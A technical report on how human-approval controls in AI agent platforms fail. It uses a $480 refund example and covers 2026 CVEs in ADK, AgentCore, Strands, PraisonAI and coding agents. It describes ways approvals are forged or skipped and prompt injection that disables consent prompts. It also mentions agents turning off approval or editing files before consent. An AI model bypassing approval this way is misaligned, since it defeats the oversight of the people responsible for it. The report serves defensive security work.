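No single CWE discussed so far specifically describes a bypassed human approval. An outside submitter proposed such an entry, *Bypass of Human Authorization Controls*, to MITRE on December 24, 2025. The GitHub account cmullaly-mitre (2025) posted the text as issue 174 in the CWE content repository. The entry would cover ways for an attacker to carry out dangerous activity without the approval that an AI agent is supposed to obtain.

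The submitter lists several causes: a configuration problem, an overly loose pattern for permitted commands, a language model that decides whether to ask a person, and an approval message unrelated to the action. The submitter also claims more than 20 vulnerabilities across products including Claude, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Copilot and Codex, most of which would let an attacker run code. The submitter had not yet published any of them and planned to present them at the RSA security conference in March 2026, so the proposal alone is weak evidence for that number.

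The issue page shows no decision on the proposal. The issue has no assignee, and its label means only that the CWE team has acknowledged receipt. Being in the repository doesn't imply acceptance, because the team adds submissions there so that community partners can follow and comment on them, as MITRE's *Contribute Weakness Content to CWE* says. The team must then decide whether each submission is suitable. Newly discovered weaknesses can take longer because they may need original research, according to CWE's *submission guidelines*.

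With a shared entry, researchers could search for bypassed approvals under one number instead of several. MITRE also has a reason to consider it, since one of its *working groups* was set up to find and fix gaps in the CWE's coverage of AI.

However, the draft groups flaws by their result, while MITRE wants entries that identify a cause precisely enough to guide a repair. It combines loose command patterns, which need tightening, with misleading approval messages, which need an accurate display and already fall under CWE-451 (misrepresentation of critical information in a user interface) on the A06 list. The draft also defines the entry by an attacker's bypass techniques, although a CWE should describe a weakness in the product, and a resumed refund can go out with no attacker involved. A narrower entry, for products that run a gated action without checking for a valid decision on that action,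 would cover the refund and identify the missing check.

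## How can a paused tool call resume without a recorded decision?

An executor can check for a valid decision only if the developers have defined what makes one valid. A decision applies to one call in one state, so the definition starts with the states a gated call passes through. The example here is a $480 sofa refund, which needs a supervisor's approval under the shop's rule.

### Seven states of a gated call

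| State | What has happened to the $480 refund | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has returned the tool call, but the platform hasn't applied its permission rules | Awaiting decision, denied |
| Awaiting decision | A rule requires a decision, so the platform holds the refund | Approved, denied, expired |
| Approved | The supervisor has approved the refund, and the platform has stored her decision | Running, expired |
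| Denied | The supervisor or a deny rule has refused the refund | None |
| Expired | The time limit passed before anyone decided or before the platform used the approval | None |
| Running | The executor has started the payment but has no result yet | Finished |
| Finished | The platform has stored the result, whether the payment succeeded or failed | None |

A gated call may start running only from the approved state. If the customer repeats her request after a denial, the model returns a new call, which starts in the proposed state.

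Frameworks don't always make it easy to tell a pending call from a decided one. TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture* describes a web library in which a call's approval field stays undefined until the user responds, then becomes true or false. Code that stops a call only when the field is false would run a refund before anyone has decided on it. According to *Agent interrupts*, the Go version of Genkit, an open-source agent framework from Google, saves a paused turn with the status "completed" and uses a separate field to show that the turn ended at an interrupt. A program that reads only the status can't distinguish a refund awaiting a decision from a settled one.

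The running state is necessary because a payment can succeed without the platform receiving confirmation. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each authorization three main states, "issued", "prepared" and "committed", which correspond roughly to approved, running and finished. The system stores the prepared state before it calls the outside service, so after a crash the next process can detect that the payment may already have gone out.

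### The condition on decision records

Every execution of a gated call must have exactly one decision record that meets all of these requirements:

- The decision is "approve".
- The record's digest matches the session, call identifier, tool and arguments of the call that the executor is about to run.
- Someone entitled to decide on this call made the decision.
- The decision came before the execution and has not expired.
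- No other execution has used the record.

Requiring the value "approve" prevents a paused tool call from resuming on a denial, a timeout entry, a blank field, or a supervisor's note that she has seen the request and will look at it later.

A digest is a short value calculated from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the value. Including the arguments in the digest prevents an approval of $480 from releasing $4,800. Including the tool's name prevents an approval for a refund from releasing store credit instead. The call identifier distinguishes otherwise identical calls, such as a customer's refunds for two sofas of the same price. The session matters because identifiers can recur. Genkit, for example, guarantees that call references are unique only within a single model response.

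The digest provides the binding, the verifiable link between a decision and the call it covers. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain that European payment rules require something similar. The rules tie the code a payer enters to the amount and the payee, so changing either one invalidates the code. The researchers also audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents, and could measure the binding in eight. In four of those eight, a hook, a stored history or the code that resumes the run could change what the platform executed after the approval.

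Arguments can also change form between the approval page and the executor. *Tool Approvals*, part of the documentation for Vercel's AI SDK library, describes schemas that transform arguments, sometimes by removing a field. When a run continues, the library repeats the transformation and checks that the result matches what the user approved. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes saving the tool's name and parameters in a snapshot when the call pauses and resuming from that snapshot, so that the parameters can't change. But the snapshot alone doesn't prove that anyone approved the call.

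Under the entitlement requirement, even a genuine "yes" doesn't count if the person who gives it isn't entitled to approve the action. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from a red-team study, in which researchers tried to make agents fail. One agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, and that person wasn't the agent's owner.

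The timing requirement excludes an approval that a supervisor adds after the money has gone, as well as an old approval given when the facts were different. The shop has to set the time limit itself if its framework doesn't. Genkit, for example, places no expiry on a paused turn.

Making each approval single-use prevents it from authorizing a second call. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent authorization, includes a theorem close to the whole condition. Each protected call must consume an unused permit that the platform issued earlier in the same task for exactly that operation and those arguments. The theorem relies on a trusted component to issue permits, so it doesn't establish who was entitled to approve.

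In Agenra, a failed call still uses up its permit, so another attempt needs a new approval. Xu and colleagues let the platform retry under the original authorization, with the same key so that the outside service can recognize the repeat. Either approach can satisfy the condition, but developers must decide whether a retry counts as a new execution.

"Exactly one" also matters when several supervisors can answer. If two of them approve the sofa refund and the platform stores two independent records, the refund could be paid twice. If one approves and the other denies, code that searches for any approval would ignore the denial. The platform therefore needs one final decision per call, even if the shop's policy requires two people to agree on it.

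### A resume request taken as proof of approval

The supervisor answers on a web page while the run is in storage, so the platform needs a way to resume the run. Developers often use one request that both restarts it and includes her answer. For example, in AG-UI's *Interrupts*, part of a protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces, the run ends at the pause, and the client starts a new run that includes the responses.

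This becomes dangerous when the server is built to treat every resume as an approval. The supervisor might open the $480 refund, decide she needs a photo of the damage, and click "Back to conversation". The page resumes the run so the agent can ask for the photo, but the server treats this as her approval and issues the refund.

No decision record exists in this case, so the payment fails the whole condition. The failure is harder to notice if the server writes an approval record every time a run resumes. The sofa refund then has an approval record in the supervisor's name, even though she never made that decision.

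In Python, Genkit checks that a restarted call has the same name, reference and arguments as a call in the session history, which keeps a client from making up a call. However, Genkit's approval component takes the approval from metadata in the resume request. The check can show that the $480 request for the sofa came from the model, but the application still has to verify that a supervisor approved it.

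Some frameworks store the decision separately from the step that resumes the run. In Agno's *With approval record*, the platform creates a database record, the client resolves it, and the run continues without the client sending the decision again. Storing the decision separately doesn't determine who may resolve the record. Agno's *User Confirmation* makes the application responsible for authorizing a caller's access to the session and its pending requests.

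### Session history replayed as authority

If the server stores no conversations, any available machine can handle each request. The browser sends the earlier messages with every new one, and the server rebuilds the session history from them. The AI SDK documentation describes this as the standard pattern for its chat interface and warns that the client controls the history.

The history can include approvals. Before running a tool, the library checks the arguments against the tool's schema and applies the approval policy again, so it still refuses a call that the server's policy denies. But the policy allows the $480 refund if a supervisor approves it, so the refund is properly authorized only if the approval in the history is genuine. The server wrongly assumes that only the supervisor could have added an approval to the history. The payment then fails the entitlement requirement, because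 the apparent decision came from someone who may control the browser but has no right to approve refunds.

The library offers an optional signature that ties an approval request to its tool, call identifier and arguments. A valid signature shows that the server asked about this call, but it doesn't identify the person who answered. That may be enough when the person chatting is also the approver, as with a personal agent. At the shop, the supervisor decides on requests that arise in the customer's chat, so the server must still check who answered.

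Developers also replay history deliberately, to investigate errors or try another path. LangChain's *Use time travel* describes two ways to do this from a checkpoint, a saved state partway through a run. A replay runs the later steps again, and a fork changes the saved state before continuing. Both make real API requests again. If an approval step comes after the checkpoint, LangGraph pauses there and requests approval again.

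An approval given before a checkpoint can still apply when someone forks the run from that checkpoint. For example, a graph might ask a supervisor to approve $480, ask the customer whether she wants the money on her card or as store credit, and then pay. The customer chooses her card and receives the money. An employee later forks the run between the two questions to test the store-credit path. The supervisor's approval carries over, so the graph pays another $480. The original approval was valid, but it should have authorized only one payment.

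LangGraph also lets a developer mark a step as already run, which is useful for testing later steps. If the developer skips the approval step this way in a system connected to the real payment company, no decision exists for the refund. The mistake is to assume that a saved position in the graph proves that every earlier step ran.

### Recovery after a crash

Agents that wait for days will encounter restarts and software updates, so engineers build systems that recover unfinished runs automatically. ADK documentation describes a plugin that does this after crashes and updates. Restate's *Google ADK* describes a service that can restore the wait for an approval in another process.

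After recovery, the sofa refund should still be waiting for a decision. A simpler recovery program may instead run every tool call that has no result, as if each one had permission to start. The sofa refund has no result while it awaits a decision, so the program pays the $480 without a recorded decision.

A crash can also cause an approved payment to be sent twice. ADK's *Resume stopped agents* explains that a resumed workflow restores saved results and runs an unfinished tool again. Tools therefore run at least once and may run more than once, so the documentation tells developers to guard against duplicates for actions such as purchases. If the shop's process crashes after the payment company sends $480 but before the platform saves the result, the resumed workflow may send the payment again. The second payment would break the single-use requirement because the supervisor approved only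 one.

Restoring an old snapshot can erase the evidence that the platform already used an approval. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on saving and restoring agents, cites a case in which single-use tokens reappeared after a restore. It also describes a model generating a new reference number after a restore, so a bank accepted the repeated call as a new transaction. If the shop stores the "used" mark in the same snapshot as the run, restoring the run also makes the old approval available again.

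Checking for duplicate calls won't catch every harmful recovery. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) measured what recovery changed in outside systems and found that one third of harmful recoveries involved deletions or wrong first-time writes, which a duplicate check misses. The check would also miss the sofa refund if recovery paid it for the first time while the supervisor was still deciding.

### A retry queue

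Payment companies have brief outages, and most failed requests succeed a few minutes later. A retry queue stores these requests so a background worker can send them again. Some systems build retries into every step. Temporal's *Google ADK integration*, for example, runs each model call and each tool that contacts an outside service as a step that the system can retry and record.

The worker that runs queued jobs usually assumes that another part of the platform checked each job before queuing it. That assumption fails if the platform reports a $480 refund awaiting a supervisor's approval as "not completed" and the queue treats this as a network error and retries the job. A minute later, the worker calls the payment company directly and sends the money, even though the supervisor hasn't answered and no decision has been recorded.

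Even a refund she has approved can be sent twice. The payment company may send the $480 but its reply may get lost on the network, so the agent times out and requests the refund again. If the platform issues a new single-use token for the second request, checking that the token is unused won't stop the duplicate, because the platform has created two tokens from one approval. Xu and colleagues call this "semantic replay".

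One study tested how agents respond when the outcome of a call is uncertain. It covered three model families, 282 high-risk actions, four kinds of uncertain outcome and three random seeds, for 10,152 runs in total. Agents frequently repeated an equivalent call. A model can do this without malicious intent, because repeating a request after a timeout is often sensible.

Xu and colleagues express the limit with three counts. For an approval that permits *b* payments, the platform may issue at most *b* authorizations, admit at most *b* executions, and cause at most *b* outside effects. For the sofa, *b* is one. The platform can enforce the first two limits with its own records. The third also depends on the payment company recognizing a repeated request, since the platform can't tell from a missing reply whether the money moved.

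A long outage can also break the timing requirement. If the supervisor's approval lasts one day and the payment company is down for two, the approval expires while the refund job is still in the queue. A worker that checks only whether the shop once approved the refund will still send it.

### Sub-agents and parallel calls

Developers divide work among sub-agents so that each handles one task. The shop's main agent might handle the conversation and pass returns to a sub-agent that has the refund tool. In some frameworks, the approval requirement belongs to the agent that calls the tool, though the developer may assume it moves with the tool.

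AI SDK's *Subagents* states that tools inside a sub-agent can't require approval and must run automatically. If the developer gives the refund tool to a sub-agent, it sends the $480 without a recorded decision, even though the same tool would pause in the main agent. A reviewer who reads only the main agent's settings could miss this.

In OpenAI's library, by contrast, approval requests from tools inside a nested agent appear on the outer run, where the application can answer them. The application can also require approval to start the nested agent, which is a separate decision. A supervisor who lets the returns agent handle the sofa hasn't approved a $480 payment. If the application used her first answer for both, the payment would go ahead based on a decision about a different call.

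Under the rule in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), if any agent or service on a call's path requires approval for an action, the call can't proceed without evidence of approval. This prevents a handoff from removing the requirement, provided that the evidence covers the final refund.

Parallel calls make it harder to match decisions to calls, even with one agent. Developers run calls together to save time, and a model can request several refunds in one response. Mistral AI lets an application decide on pending calls individually or as a batch. OpenAI's library can use one approval for a sequence of mouse actions and clicks. An approval page for a batch has to show every action in it, because a supervisor who sees only the first can't meaningfully approve the others.

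The platform must also deliver each answer to the right call. For parallel branches, LangChain tells developers to match answers by interrupt ID. But when one node has several interrupts in sequence, LangGraph matches answers by position. If the code skips one of those interrupts after resuming, the answers can shift to the wrong interrupts.

For example, a node may request approval for a $120 rug refund and then for a $480 sofa refund. The supervisor approves the rug refund, and the node pauses again for the sofa. Meanwhile, a manager raises the limit for refunds without approval to $150. The supervisor rejects the sofa refund, and the node restarts from its beginning. The rug refund no longer needs approval, so the code skips that request. The sofa request is now first, so it receives the first stored answer, which was "approve". The executor then pays the $480 refund using the supervisor's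 approval for the rug. LangChain warns developers not to skip approval requests conditionally within a node.

### A timeout or error treated as consent

A developer may let refunds go through after a day without an answer, so that they aren't held up whenever a supervisor is ill. The developer is assuming that a supervisor who objected would have answered, but she may never have seen the request. The sofa refund is then issued with no decision record, or with one that contains "timed out" instead of "approve".

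The shop's rule requires a supervisor to approve refunds above $100, so its timer isn't authorized to approve a $480 refund, even if the shop calls the timer a policy service and the platform records the timeout as an approval. The timer's answer could count as an approval if the shop's rules let it decide on refunds of this size.

The sample in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* cancels an action if nobody approves it before a timeout, which is five minutes by default. It accepts a decision only if the request identifier matches the pending one. The timer survives disruptions, so the deadline still applies after a restart.

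Errors can have the same effect as a permissive timeout. In the AI SDK, the tool runs if an approval function returns nothing, just as it does if the function returns that approval is unnecessary. This default keeps simple functions short. But suppose the shop's developer assumes the function always makes a choice, when it has branches for dollars and euros and returns nothing for pounds. The platform then pays every refund in pounds without a decision.

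Error-handling code can prevent the pause by mistake. LangChain explains that LangGraph pauses a run by raising an exception, the mechanism programs use to report errors. Developers often catch exceptions so that a small failure won't stop the whole program. If their code catches every exception around the approval step, it also catches the pause, and LangGraph doesn't stop. If that code then logs a warning and continues to the payment, the $480 goes out before the supervisor receives the request. In Python, Genkit avoids this problem by using a kind of exception that the usual catch-all handler doesn't catch.

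### Four cases that look alike in the logs

After an unauthorized refund, the platform's main log may contain only three entries: the run paused, the run resumed, and the executor paid $480. Four sequences of events can produce those entries. To tell which one occurred, an investigator needs the approval endpoint's log, the decision store, and a log of the records the executor read.

| What happened | Approval endpoint's log | Decision store | Record the executor read |
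|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody made a decision | No decision on the sofa | No record for the sofa | None |
| The supervisor decided, but the platform didn't store it | Her decision on the sofa | No record for the sofa | None |
| The platform stored her decision, but the executor never checked it | Her decision on the sofa | A record for the sofa | None |
| The executor checked a decision on a different call | A decision on the rug | A record for the rug | The rug's record |

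Every refund spends some time without a decision, which is normal until the executor pays. The investigator then has to find out why it paid. The executor may never have checked for a decision record, or it may have checked, found none and failed open. The investigator can't tell which happened from a log that records only successful lookups.

In the decision store, an approval that was never saved can look the same as one that was never given. The supervisor may correctly remember clicking "Approve", but the endpoint could have crashed before saving her answer, or the answer could have gone to the wrong run. Google documents that, when its resume feature is active, a confirmation with the wrong invocation identifier starts a new invocation instead of continuing the one awaiting confirmation. If the executor makes the payment without a stored decision, her memory may explain the misunderstanding,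 but it doesn't meet the requirement for a recorded decision.

When the platform stores a decision but the executor never checks it, the flaw can stay hidden for months. If the supervisor approves every refund, each payment has a matching approval, and an audit comparing the two finds nothing wrong. The flaw becomes visible only when the executor pays a refund that she has denied or not yet decided on.

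If the platform checks the wrong approval record, the log still contains an accurate entry such as "approval found", so the check is easy to mistake for a successful one. The investigator has to compare the digest in that record with the sofa refund's session, call identifier, tool and arguments. This may be impossible if the platform stored only the supervisor's name and the word "approved".

Even with complete records, an outside investigator depends on the company that kept them. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes and found that none produced an approval record that a third party could verify.

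## What failed in the agent frameworks repaired in 2026?

In 2026, vendors repaired several flaws that let agent platforms run tools without a valid request or approval. Some platforms ran a tool call without checking that the model had requested it or that a genuine approval covered it. Others had an approval step, but the approval didn't cover the action that followed.

Most of these flaws have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The organization that issues the CVE record often sets the score, and that organization may also be the vendor.

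### Forged confirmations

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) pauses a tool that needs confirmation until a response arrives in the session history. In the Python library before version 2.5.0, an attacker who could add or change events in that history could forge the response and make ADK run a tool. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published the flaw on July 29 as CVE-2026-18236. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), ADK did not check:

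- whether the tool belonged to the agent that was running;
- whether the tool required confirmation at all;
- whether the confirmed arguments matched the original call in the history.

Suppose the shop also has an agent that only answers questions about orders and has no refund tool. The platform should reject any refund confirmation there. It should also reject a confirmation for a tool that never needed one, because there is no paused call to release. Comparing the arguments ties a decision to a call, but a platform that does so can still lack the other two checks.

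Google scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), assuming that the attacker needs no privileges, and classified it as incorrect authorization (CWE-863). *CoreBreak*, trackr.live's independent analysis of this flaw and three related ones, notes that the privileges an attacker actually needs depend on how the developer built the application. An application that accepts history from any visitor is far more exposed than one whose history only the platform can write.

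Google released the repaired version on July 16, about two weeks before the public record appeared. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, marks every earlier version as affected because the database has no record of which change introduced the flaw. The list may therefore include versions that never had the flaw.

The same release fixed a second flaw, according to trackr.live. With ADK's resume feature turned on, the library also accepted tool calls inside events written by the user. The argument check, which matches a confirmation to the recorded call, proves little if the user could have written both. The CVE record doesn't cover this second flaw, so trackr.live advises teams to track it separately.

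Companies that used ADK confirmations as evidence of human approval also have to reconsider their records from before version 2.5.0. Those records may be accurate, but a confirmation from those versions doesn't prove on its own that ADK ran the tool and arguments the approver saw. Even after the repair, the three checks only link a confirmation to a call. They don't establish who sent it, so the application still has to verify that the sender was entitled to approve.

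### Tool calls that the model never made

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a managed agent service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its harness is the software that calls the model and runs the tools the model requests. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (August 4, 2026) describes how a caller could include a tool call in a request and have the harness run it without a model turn. The harness did not check that the call had come from the model.

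The caller had to be authenticated and could reach only the tools configured on that harness, so a harness that offered only order lookups could not be used to pay a refund. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw at 8.6 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 under CVSS 3.1. By July 31, AWS had changed the service to reject such calls before they reach the agent's loop, and customers did not need to install anything.

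Controls attached to the model could not protect against this flaw. An instruction to refuse large refunds has no effect if the platform never calls the model, and a filter on the model's output has nothing to inspect. AWS says callers could bypass the model and "associated security controls", but doesn't specify whether a check inside a tool would still have run. If the shop's executor had required a supervisor's approval for every large refund, a caller who bypassed the model would still have needed that approval to release the money.

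Two Vercel packages that connect the coding agents Codex and OpenCode to an application had a related flaw. The agent works in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access, and a relay passes its requests to tools on the host system. Those tools may look up secrets or deploy software, so the relay has to distinguish the agent's requests from those of other programs in the sandbox.

The relay accepted a request if the program's command line contained the path of an approved helper script. This check couldn't confirm which program was running or whether the model had requested the tool. Untrusted code in the sandbox, such as a malicious dependency, could therefore use the host's tools without a matching request from the model. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and *CVE-2026-64651 Detail* list the same conditions for an attack: a Linux system, an active session with at least one host tool, and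 untrusted code already running in the sandbox. Both flaws have a medium score of 6.3 and the label CWE-863.

Vercel repaired both packages on July 10, ten days before the CVE records appeared. Users need at least version 1.0.29 of the Codex package or 1.0.28 of the OpenCode package. The relay now ignores the command line and requires a short-lived, single-use authorization that matches the tool name and input of a call it has observed the model make. For teams that can't update, NVD suggests keeping untrusted code out of the sandbox or limiting the host tools to harmless operations.

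The title of Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64650* (2026) refers to the Codex harness, but the description names the OpenCode package. A team that searches vulnerability records by package name could miss the Codex update, so it should check the versions of both packages.

Security researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented the Google, AWS and Vercel flaws together as "CoreBreak" at Black Hat USA in August. According to trackr.live, the common failure was running a tool without a trustworthy link to a "model-authorized event". That phrase can mislead when a tool needs approval, because a model can request a $480 refund but can't authorize it. Vercel's repair confirms only that the model made the request.

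### One approval for every command

A genuine approval can also cover more than the person intended. PraisonAI, a Python framework for agents, showed users a shell command's arguments and asked for approval before running it, but stored the approval under the tool's name alone. After a user approved one harmless command, PraisonAI ran every later command in the same execution without asking.

According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33895* (2026), which carries the April 10 advisory, the prompt was misleading because it displayed a specific command and requested approval to execute "this" tool. The user could reasonably think that the answer covered only that command, but PraisonAI applied it to later calls without telling her. Claude Code's "don't ask again" option also covers later calls, but the user chooses that lasting approval. PraisonAI's approval had no time limit, and the code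 that ran tools never called the framework's function for clearing stored approvals.

PraisonAI also passed all of its environment variables to each command. These settings often include passwords and access keys, so an agent following injected instructions could obtain the user's keys after she had approved something harmless.

Enginsight's *CVE-2026-56074* rates the flaw 5.5 (medium) and lists versions before 1.5.128 as affected. The score reflects that an attack requires local access and user interaction. It uses CVSS 3.1, so it isn't directly comparable with ADK's 9.3, which uses CVSS 4.0.

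To repair approvals for critical tools, the advisory proposed that PraisonAI either store a digest of the tool's name and arguments or request approval again before every call. With the digest, an identical command could still run repeatedly, because the advisory's sample code doesn't mark an approval as used. This is mostly harmless for a tool that lists files, but a refund tool with the same design could pay the same $120 several times on one approval, so requesting approval for every call is safer there.

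### A consent step that the model could turn off

Strands Agents is an open-source library for building agents, and Amazon maintains a package of ready-made tools for it. The package's shell tool asks the operator to approve commands before running them. AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), a bulletin from August 3, that the tool's arguments included a setting that turned this prompt off. The model fills in those arguments, so it could bypass the operator's approval.

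An attack required an agent that had the shell tool and read content containing malicious instructions. If the model followed them and changed the setting, the command ran on the agent's host without approval. OSV's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) lists a score of 7.5. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.8.0 and advised users who couldn't update to withhold the shell tool from agents that read untrusted content. For agents that have the tool, it recommended an isolated environment with few privileges.

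The consent step could also fail without injected instructions. A model could choose the setting on its own, for example because an earlier command had stalled waiting for an answer.

Three weeks later, AWS disclosed a similar flaw in the same package's tool for running Python code. AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) explains that the model could turn off the prompt by going through another tool that calls several tools at once. Only agents with both tools were affected. In version 0.8.5, the Python tool reads the setting only from an environment variable that the operator controls. The operator should make this choice, because the prompt exists to get the operator's consent.

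Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) gives the Python flaw a score of 9.2, compared with 7.5 for the shell flaw. The published scoring details give both flaws the same harm rating and differ only in that Amazon assumed a user had to take an active part in the attack for the shell flaw, but made no such assumption for the Python flaw. A team that used the scores to decide which tool to update first would mostly be relying on that assumption.

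### Prompts that named the wrong file

Coding agents often ask permission before they edit a file. The file name in the prompt can be misleading if it belongs to a symbolic link, a folder entry that points to a file elsewhere. *GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz on July 8, describes tests of six coding agents on projects that contained such links. An attack required the user to open a malicious project and ask the agent to follow the project's instructions. The agent could then change a sensitive file outside the project, which in some cases would let an attacker take control of the computer.

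The agents failed in different ways, and the vendors disagreed about whether the behavior was a vulnerability.

| Coding agent | What Wiz observed | Vendor's response by July 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | The agent changed the file, then offered to undo the change | AWS repaired it in language server 1.69.0 and assigned CVE-2026-12958 |
| Claude Code | The prompt named the link instead of the actual file | Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model |
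| Cursor | The preview named the link instead of the actual file | Cursor repaired it in version 3.0 and issued CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google Antigravity | The prompt named the link instead of the actual file | Google repaired it and was considering whether to issue a CVE |
| Augment | The agent read and changed files without asking | Augment acknowledged the report but announced no repair |
| Windsurf | The agent changed the file before the user could accept or reject it | Its maker, Cognition, acknowledged the report but announced no repair |

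Wiz rated the flaw high for Amazon Q and critical for Augment, Cursor, Antigravity and Windsurf. It listed the severity for Claude Code as disputed. The ratings are qualitative and have no CVSS scores.

In three of the six cases, an accurate prompt would not have been enough, because the agent had already acted or never asked for approval. Wiz recommends that a coding agent determine which file it would actually write to before it displays the prompt, warn the user if that file is outside the project, and wait for approval before writing anything.

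A digest of the arguments may not catch a misleading file name. If the call contains the link's name both when the user approves it and when the executor runs it, the arguments match, so the decision record also has to cover the file the link points to. The shop would have the same problem if its supervisor approved a refund to "the customer's saved card" without seeing which card the platform had on file.

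Anthropic argued that the user had agreed to trust the folder when she started Claude Code there and had then approved the edit. A coding agent can't judge every project its user chooses to trust, and a malicious project can cause harm in many other ways, for example through its build scripts. On this view, the decision to trust the folder is the main protection.

Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. In its test, Claude Code identified the target as a settings file in its displayed reasoning, but the approval prompt showed only the harmless name. Wiz has the stronger argument about the prompt, because a user who trusts a project may still want to review individual edits, and the prompt is useful only if it names the file that will change. AWS, Cursor and Google all treated the behavior as something to fix.

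It is unclear when Anthropic made its own change. Wiz lists Claude Code 2.1.42 as affected and says versions from 2.1.173 onward warn about sensitive files. Anthropic told Wiz it had added a warning in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Both accounts could be true if the early warning didn't appear in the situation Wiz tested, but neither company has published an explanation.

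### How much the disclosures reveal about attacks

Researchers found these flaws in products they had chosen to examine, and the vendors or databases then published them. The cases show that approval controls can fail in widely different products, but not how many agent platforms have such flaws, because nobody tested a representative sample. Wiz found a problem in all six coding agents it tested, but it chose well-known products and looked for one type of flaw. A product with many disclosures isn't necessarily worse than one with none, since the other product may have had less scrutiny.

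Evidence of actual attacks is also limited. As of August, trackr.live found no public evidence that anyone had exploited the four CoreBreak flaws outside research. Google's scoring information for ADK lists only proof-of-concept exploitation, meaning a demonstrated attack. HOL, a vulnerability tracker, does not mark the Strands shell flaw as known to be exploited, but it advises readers to keep checking that status. Wiz's results come from its own tests.

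The absence of reported attacks is less reassuring because companies can't easily detect them. On AgentCore, a customer must turn on a monitoring setting once per account to get traces, which are detailed records of a run. trackr.live warns that customers often miss this step because skipping it produces no error. AWS's general audit log shows who called the service but may not include the content of the messages.

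An investigator with complete traces can look for a tool that ran before the model's first turn, but that search would miss an unauthorized call later in the trace, after the model had made an ordinary request. To find such calls, the investigator has to match every tool execution with the request that led to it, which is difficult if the platform didn't record the connection.

### Who is responsible for checking the history?

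AWS's repair of AgentCore did not change the open-source Strands library. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* states that an agent treats its message history as trusted input. If an application gives the Python library a history that ends in a tool call, the library runs that tool without first calling the model. Strands tells developers to build the history from their own application and not to let outside callers shape it. According to trackr.live, the library still worked this way in early August, and the behavior had no CVE of its own.

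There is a sound reason for it. When an application resumes a paused run, the history may properly end with a tool call the model made earlier, and running that call is then the correct next step. The library receives only a list of messages, so it can't determine whether the list came from a protected database or a stranger's browser. The developer does know, so Strands relies on the developer to protect the history.

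Removing tool calls from an untrusted history does not make it safe. Strands warns that a caller could still mislead the model with a false tool result. In the shop's case, a false result from the order-lookup tool might state that a customer had paid $480 for a sofa she never bought. The model could then request a refund itself, without a forged tool call. If the framework rejected only forged tool calls, a developer might wrongly conclude that the rest of the history was safe.

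AWS and Microsoft divide the work similarly. In its documentation for the AgentCore harness, AWS makes customers responsible for deciding who may call an agent and for validating input. Microsoft describes security in its Agent Framework as a shared responsibility and also leaves input validation to developers.

According to Redpanda's *CoreBreak proves agent guardrails must live outside the agent*, Ingber and Ivgi called for platforms to reject tool calls written by callers, check authorization when a tool runs, and tie each execution to the exact model event and authorization that produced it. Redpanda promotes its own controls of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on its product.

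A single framework may support many applications, and if each developer must protect the history, each one has to find the warning, identify every place where outside data can enter, and write a correct filter. The filter is easy to get wrong. Strands explains that removing a tool call from the end of a history can expose another one before it, so the code must keep removing them until none remains at the end. trackr.live claims that most filters miss this, though it gives no figures. A check in the framework would protect developers who never read the warning.

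The framework can also keep the necessary evidence more easily than the application can. It receives the model's response and later starts the tool, so it can record the original call and compare it with the one about to run. An application would have to duplicate part of the framework to do the same.

The case for a check in the framework is stronger for gated tools, even if every application protects its history perfectly. A genuine history can end with the model's request for a $480 refund whether or not the supervisor has approved it. Strands's advice addresses forged history, so following it wouldn't stop a refund that the supervisor hasn't approved.

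Strands's position is easier to defend for tools that need no approval, since a trusted history that ends in a tool call may be all the evidence the executor needs. The application must still control who can write to that history, because comparing the model's request with the supervisor's decision won't reveal a forgery if a caller can forge both.

AWS customers who use the managed harness received the repair automatically, but those who run their own agent code on AgentCore Runtime, the service underneath it, did not. trackr.live quotes AWS as stating that Runtime "provides no server-side protection" against tool calls supplied by callers. A company therefore needs to know which service it uses before assuming that AWS has fixed the problem.

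### How the official labels compare with A01 and A06

The CVE records mostly describe these flaws by their immediate effect or the type of input involved. The table lists the records' labels beside weaknesses from OWASP's Insecure Design category (A06) that also fit the published descriptions. The last column is an interpretation and is not part of the records.

| Flaw | Label | A06 weakness that also fits |
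|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | CWE-863, incorrect authorization | CWE-642: an attacker could change the state that ADK relied on |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | CWE-1287, improper validation of the type of input | CWE-501: the harness mixed callers' tool calls with the model's |
| Two Vercel packages | CWE-863, incorrect authorization | CWE-807: the relay trusted the text of a command line |
| PraisonAI | CWE-863, incorrect authorization | CWE-451: the prompt misstated what the approval covered |
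| Strands shell tool | CWE-1427, improper neutralization of input used for prompting a language model | CWE-807: the consent step relied on a value from the model |

Four of the six CVEs carry CWE-863, which belongs to Broken Access Control (A01). None carries the A06 weakness in the last column. A company that counted these cases by official label would see an access control problem and little sign of insecure design.

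The public records don't show how much of the problem was design, because they identify the missing check but don't include the vendors' written designs, which might have required it. PraisonAI and the Strands shell tool are the clearest candidates for A06 (insecure design). PraisonAI's function for storing approvals kept only the tool's name, and Strands gave the model a setting that controlled the operator's prompt. Either design could produce the flaw even if a developer implemented it without a coding error.

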